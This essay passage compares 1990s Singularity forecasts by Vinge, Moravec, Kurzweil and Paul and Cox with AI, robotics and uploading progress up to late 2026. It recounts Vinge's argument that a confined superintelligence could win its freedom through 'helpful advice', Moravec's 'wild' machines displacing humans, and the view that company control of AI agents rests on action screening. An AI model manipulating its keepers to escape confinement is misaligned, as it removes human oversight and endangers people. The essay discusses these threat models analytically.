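Max More thought human-level AI fairly plausible but doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow, or that it would transform the world within weeks, since it would still need money and other people's cooperation. In reply, Vinge referred More to his own argument for a very fast transition, which rested on an analogy with earlier leaps in thinking speed. The analogy gives a reason to expect a faster mind to have ideas sooner, but not to expect laboratories, factories and governments to keep up with it. Vinge added that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one.

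Hanson also objected to Vinge's claim that the world after the Singularity would be unknowable. He thought any creature capable of general reasoning could understand a cleverer one at least roughly. Vinge conceded he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was more confident of a milder one, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) found it hard to object to the milder claim.

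Vinge himself suggested a more damaging possibility, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". If the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, each doubling of that power adds the same fixed amount of usefulness. Exponential growth in computing would then yield only steady progress in what computers can do. Vinge didn't claim this was true, but he said how people might find out. He would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers kept treating large systems as conventional engineering, and would expect the Singularity if they turned to less predictable methods resembling biology.

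### Could people stay in control?

Moravec had a plan for keeping people comfortable. In 1994 he predicted that robots would take over essential industries and leave most people without an income. Voters would then tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". Robots would have no vote. People would build something like the whole of corporate law into the companies' software, so that obeying it was one of the companies' own goals, and would program law-abiding companies to suppress any that went wrong.

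Vinge had already doubted in 1993 that such rules would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the dangerous version. He also doubted that the machine could be confined. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, he argued, it would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

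Moravec's plan therefore depends on every company and country accepting the same restrictions, which would be hard to get rivals to do. In 1998 Vinge imagined two states racing to build a military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently, and both taking greater and greater risks toward the end. He thought this "might be a real extinction event".

Moravec didn't expect human control to last either. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he wrote that people could persuade "tame" superintelligences to support them for a while, but that the future belonged to the "wild" ones. He advised us "to bow out when we can no longer contribute". This didn't alarm him much, because he regarded the machines as our children. In *Mind Children*, he had already described a world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial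 progeny".

Vinge was less certain. He thought physical extinction was possible but might not be the worst outcome, since minds as capable as ours could end up as specialised components inside larger ones. At best, people would become their own successors and live as long as they liked. Even then, he thought, a mind would have to keep growing to avoid repeating itself, and might eventually have little fellow feeling for the person it once was.

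### Kurzweil's calendar

Kurzweil was the most willing to name years. Lombardo (2023) lists several of his dates in a survey of forecasts in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*. Kurzweil predicted that people would deal with software agents with human-like personalities by around 2019, and that by about 2020 computers would be invisible, built into clothing, with few keyboards left. He expected most human communication to be with machines by 2029.

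Kurzweil put the brain at 20 million billion calculations a second, about 200 times Moravec's figure, yet he expected personal computers to match the brain by 2020, some years earlier than Moravec did. Since his target was nearly eight doublings higher, he must have assumed much faster growth. His later dates confirm this. He expected one computer to equal a thousand human brains by about 2030, which means ten doublings in ten years, and a personal computer to exceed all living human brains combined by 2050, which requires slightly more than one doubling a year.

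Kurzweil argued that this growth began before the microchip. Electrical calculating machines doubled in power about every three years early in the twentieth century, and computers were doubling every year by the end of it. He expected optical, quantum or nanotechnological computers to take over when silicon reached its limits. He explained the pattern by a general law that order increases exponentially as evolution proceeds. The earlier changes of technology are decent evidence that engineers might manage another. The law adds little to that evidence, because it is so vague that we can't use it to predict whether the next doubling will take one year or five.

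Rubin attributes to Kurzweil, Moravec, and Paul and Cox as a group the argument that much of the software needed for fast hardware would come from scanning brains and copying what the scanners found. But Moravec was sceptical of imitating nervous systems directly. In 1993 he called this approach very slow, partly because examining a working brain in detail is so tedious, though he allowed that new instruments might change this. He expected faster progress from building robots and adding one ability at a time.

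### Paul and Cox beside the others

A dagger marks the cells that rest only on the publisher's release, which includes the passage from chapter 1.

| Forecaster | Date | Route | Role of uploading | Fate of humans | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Cox (1996) | Probably within the lifespan of many people alive in 1996† | Computing, neuroscience and nanotechnology combined† | Personal immortality† | A better competitor crowds them out, but humanity continues without biological bodies | Welcoming |
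| Moravec (1988–1999) | Human-level robots by about 2040 | Four generations of robots, as computing gets cheaper | A way for individuals to keep up, at least for a time | Comfortable retirement, then disappearance | Welcoming |
| Vinge (1993) | 2005–2030 | AI, networks, links between people and computers, or biology | Not one of his routes | Anything from extinction to becoming their own successors | Hopeful and frightened |
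| Kurzweil (1999) | Personal computers match a brain by 2020 and a thousand brains by 2030 | Exponential growth in computing, plus brain scanning | Central, since people become software | They continue as software | Welcoming |

Paul and Cox agreed most closely with Moravec. Like him, they believed that a mind is a physical process that engineers can reproduce, that machines would outcompete people, and that individuals might escape this by changing bodies. Moravec had published all of this by 1988, so the main argument of *Beyond Humanity* would have been familiar to readers of *Mind Children*.

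Paul and Cox's evolutionary framing was only partly their own. According to a blurb carried by the Secular Policy Institute, Darwin recognised the power of evolutionary change but failed to see how profoundly, or how soon, science and technology would alter our minds. Moravec also reasoned from evolution, and in more detail, since he modelled his robot generations on animal brains. They differed mostly in emphasis, as Moravec wrote about parents and children, whereas Paul and Cox wrote about a species losing its niche to a competitor. Their picture is colder and arguably more honest, because comparing humans and robots to parents and children does not suggest that the robots could drive humans to extinction.

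Paul and Cox have a better claim to originality on religion, which their publisher made a selling point. Vinge went only as far as quoting, at the end of his essay, the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once we can no longer comprehend it. Moravec called the coming world "supernatural", but he was describing what machines might do, not commenting on anyone's faith.

Paul and Cox's forecasts were the least precise of the four sets, at least in the passages that their publisher and Rubin printed, which don't even estimate the brain's computing power. Moravec and Kurzweil named intermediate steps that people could check decade by decade, and Vinge gave a latest date. The lifespan forecast in the release is compatible with all the others, since many people alive in 1996 would still be alive if superhuman machines arrived in 2029, 2030 or 2040.

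## How well have the forecasts held up by December 2026?

Thirty years after *Beyond Humanity* came out, AI systems can do some of the hardest intellectual work, while robots still struggle with housework and nobody has uploaded a person. The forecasts about machine intellect look much better than the ones about bodies and immortality, though the predicted dates for most of them haven't arrived yet.

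| Claim | Paul and Cox | Moravec | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines overtake human intellect | Undecided, but on course | Undecided until 2040, and ahead of schedule in reasoning | Undecided until 2030 | Wrong about 2020, otherwise undecided |
| Route | Right about computing, wrong so far about neuroscience and nanotechnology | Right about computing, wrong that it had to be cheap | Borne out, since AI was one of his four routes | Right about computing, wrong so far about brain scanning |
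| Uploading | Undecided | Undecided | No forecast | Undecided |
| Machines replace people | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

Robots are missing from the table because Moravec was the one who gave them a decade-by-decade schedule. They are running late.

### Machine intellect

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one, and that several independently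 written checkers accept it. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reported that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error. He ran his checks with Claude Code, so AI also helped with the checking.

Programs could already prove theorems when Moravec was writing in 1993, but mathematicians had failed to solve this problem for 167 years. In mathematics, at least, a machine has now done something the best people in the field could not do alone.

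Mathematics and software suit AI unusually well, though, because a computer can check the answers. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

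METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, and they did worse. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is hard when success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

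Even so, AI now does a good deal of AI research. In August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90%, as Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. It did none of the work fully autonomously. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so the rise is probably more informative than the exact percentage. The company released the figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it argued that the public needs to see how far AI is building its own successors.

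AI models look less capable when tested on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same complaint with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in the companies' real work with the length that benchmark trends imply for the same models. The benchmark-based length is 33 times the real-work length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. From his numbers, the real-work length works out to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from general capability scores, which may exaggerate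 the gap. He also acknowledges that some of the real tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. But the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Machines have overtaken people in some kinds of thinking but not others. Paul and Cox's forecast and Vinge's are both on course but not yet fulfilled. Moravec expected a human-level robot in about 2040, and the reasoning part of his forecast has come true early.

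### The route

Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks. Engineers train them on enormous amounts of text, images and other data, adjusting their internal connections until they predict the data well, and then train them further on tasks. Nobody writes out the rules the networks follow. Neuroscience inspired the original design with a crude sketch of how neurons connect, but nobody scanned a brain to get the software. This counts against the brain-scanning route that Rubin attributed to Kurzweil, Moravec, and Paul and Cox, though less against Moravec himself, who had called direct imitation of nervous systems slow. Nanotechnology in the sense of building things atom by atom hasn't contributed either, unless one counts ordinary chipmaking.

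Growth in computing explains a lot of the timing. Moravec expected a $1,000 machine to match his estimate of the brain's computing power, 100 trillion instructions a second, by about 2030. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090, a $1,999 graphics card that can do about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second. These operations aren't the same as the general-purpose instructions Moravec counted, so the match is loose, but it is remarkably good for a forecast made in the 1990s.

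But a brain's worth of computing turned out not to be enough. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Moravec's brain-sized computer would have needed about 6,000 years:

2 × 10²⁵ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations a second = 2 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 6,300 years

OpenAI did it in months by using thousands of expensive chips at once. Moravec had thought nobody would do this, because it made no sense to tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person. He overlooked that a trained model can be copied. A company pays for training once and can then run the same model for millions of customers, so it can reasonably spend an amount that would be absurd for one artificial person.

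The timing also depended on training data and network design, which Moore's law doesn't cover. Researchers had a workable method for training neural networks in the 1980s, but they lacked the web's supply of text, and the network design behind current language models dates only from 2017. Chip speed explains why such models didn't appear in 1990, but not why they appeared in the early 2020s rather than in, say, 2012 or 2035.

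By Vinge's test, the move from conventional engineering to less predictable methods counts in favour of the Singularity. But his pessimistic alternative, that each doubling of computing power might add only a fixed amount of usefulness, has not been fully ruled out. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a language model's prediction errors shrink by about the same modest percentage each time its developers multiply the training computation by ten. However, recent mathematics suggests that a small drop in error can bring a large gain in usefulness.

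### Robots

On a generous reading, Moravec's first generation of robots arrived roughly on time. The Roomba vacuum cleaner, which went on sale in 2002, had about the lizard-like competence he expected, but it did only one chore, and he had in mind a general machine that could do many. The mouse-like learning robots he expected in the 2010s existed in laboratories but not in homes.

By his schedule, homes should now be getting robots comparable to monkeys. The nearest product is NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X. In July, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota* (Mielnik, 2026) reported that NEO would reach American homes late in the year, for $20,000 or $499 a month, with human operators steering it at first. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026), in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, described NEO as already on sale, but controlled by an operator in a virtual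 reality headset. The mechanical parts are good. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes hands with tendons, a sense of touch and adjustable grip, but concludes that NEO still lacks the reliable autonomy it needs for everyday chores.

Industry is a little further along. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) classes most humanoids as either research and showpiece machines or machines in early use in factories and warehouses. It cites an estimate that makers shipped 16,500 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, almost all of them from China. That was up 347% from only about 3,700 a year earlier.

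Moravec expected his monkey-like robot to set out candles and explain that its owner liked candlelit dinners. A chatbot can now easily give the explanation, but NEO may still need an operator in a headset to place the candles. Household robots are therefore a decade or more behind his timetable, and progress would have to be very quick for them to reach the monkey stage by 2030. The delay does support his point that seeing and moving are harder than reasoning. The graphics card above has about twenty times the power he assigned to a monkey, so hardware isn't the obstacle. A likelier one is a lack of data, since the web contains a vast record of what people write but very little about what their hands feel when they pick up a glass.

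### Uploading and machine consciousness

Copying a mind starts with mapping a brain, and researchers have so far mapped only very small brains or small parts of larger ones. In October 2024, Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published a wiring diagram in *Nature* of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many. In April 2025, a large team published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain.

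Mapping a brain's wiring also doesn't reproduce a mind. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simplified computer simulation from the fly's wiring and correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding when the fly tastes sugar. The result is impressive, but it is a long way from reproducing what a particular fly had learned. To make such maps, researchers also have to cut a dead brain into thousands of thin slices, whereas the patient in Moravec's imagined procedure was awake and could decide not to go through with it.

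None of this shows that uploading is impossible, so the promise of "personal immortality" remains undecided. But the good outcome Paul and Cox predicted required neuroscience to keep pace with computing, and computing is far ahead. If the trend continues, people will face the "better and more competitive organism" long before they have any chance of joining it by uploading.

Whether such an organism would be conscious is a separate question, on which experts have opinions but no agreed test. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system, including a brain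 simulation, that is capable of subjective experience. They asked about digital minds whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human.

| Digital minds exist by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The median respondent put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%, so Paul and Cox's basic premise has plenty of support in this group. But Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital mind research groups, and they warn that they probably overrepresented people who find the idea plausible or important. They also cite a larger survey in which both AI researchers and the American public gave 2050 as the median date for even odds, which suggests the bias may not have much changed the date their own respondents gave.

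Respondents thought that brain simulations were the most likely type of digital mind to be capable of experience, but that the first digital minds would probably be machine-learning systems. Such a system might be conscious without being a continuation of any person. Digital minds could therefore arrive, as Paul and Cox forecast, without bringing the human immortality they also forecast.

Chatbots were already holding fluent conversations by 2025, and by the argument Rubin attributed to these writers, a machine that responds like a person deserves the same benefit of the doubt as a neighbour. Given the 4.5% figure for that year, most respondents evidently wanted more than fluent conversation.

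### Replacement

Nothing has displaced humans, who number over eight billion and still run the world's governments, companies and armies. The question is whether the forecasters who expect displacement soon have good reasons.

The forecasting group AI Futures Project has made the boldest current forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AIs will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

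Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They take this to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. If the estimate is right, the feedback that Good and Vinge predicted has begun, and Hanson's doubt that smarter tools help people build even smarter ones faster looks weaker than it did in 1998.

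But outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, because Anthropic redacted it. METR disclosed that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. It would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and a speed-up of 1.3 times would leave little to explain.

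Naam thinks such forecasts mislead people about future growth as well as present ability. Between June and October, the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's trend implied, or than the AI Futures Project had expected in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. But Naam had hardly any data from Anthropic, and METR's estimate is for Anthropic alone. Naam and METR could both be right if Anthropic is well ahead of its rivals.

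Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows down, an assumption that has become less safe. At the start of December, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) carried reports that Anthropic was delaying training its next model over safety and self-improvement concerns, and that OpenAI had joined its call for a slower pace without making specific commitments. Paul argued in 2015 that nobody could stop the development of thinking machines. A delay at one company shows that developers have some choice about speed, but it doesn't refute his claim.

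Even AI that beats every expert wouldn't have replaced people, because people could still decide what it does. Anthropic at least tries to keep that control. According to company figures in Soni's report, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic said it screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, which comes to more than 20,000.

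Paul and Cox expected a competitor that would push people aside. These agents are more like a workforce, but they make far too many decisions for people to review each one, so the company's control over them depends on how good the screening is.

### How dates change the score

Kurzweil's forecasts are the easiest of the five writers' to check because he named years. The fullest assessment is *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong divided the 2019 forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 105 statements and asked volunteers to grade each on a five-point scale from true to false. The 34 who responded rated more than half of the statements false, the lowest grade on the scale. An earlier assessment of the same kind found Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 about half right and half wrong.

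Kurzweil had graded himself more generously in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), where he judged 127 of 147 predictions for 2009 (86%) to be correct or essentially correct. Some of the difference comes from loose wording, which lets a sympathetic grader choose a reading that fits what happened.

Armstrong told his volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019, so a prediction that came true in 2023 counts as false, just like one that never comes true. For example, Kurzweil expected software agents with human-like personalities by around 2019, and this counts as false even though ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Invisible computers and the near disappearance of the keyboard, by contrast, still show no sign of arriving.

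His dates for hardware have also held up badly. His estimate of the brain's computing speed was more than 500 times the speed of a leading graphics card of 2020. For one computer to equal a thousand brains by about 2030, a successor to the RTX 5090 would have to be nearly 200,000 times as fast as that card. Counting the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use would narrow this gap, but would not come close to closing it.

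The forecast in *Beyond Humanity* can't miss its deadline for decades, because it allows for any date "within the lifespan of many who are alive today." So many different futures would satisfy it that it would earn less credit for coming true than Vinge's forecast. Vinge took more of a risk in 1993 by setting a 25-year window. If greater-than-human intelligence appears in 2029, both forecasts will have been right. If it appears in 2035, Vinge will have been wrong, or at least surprised, while Moravec, Paul and Cox could still be right.
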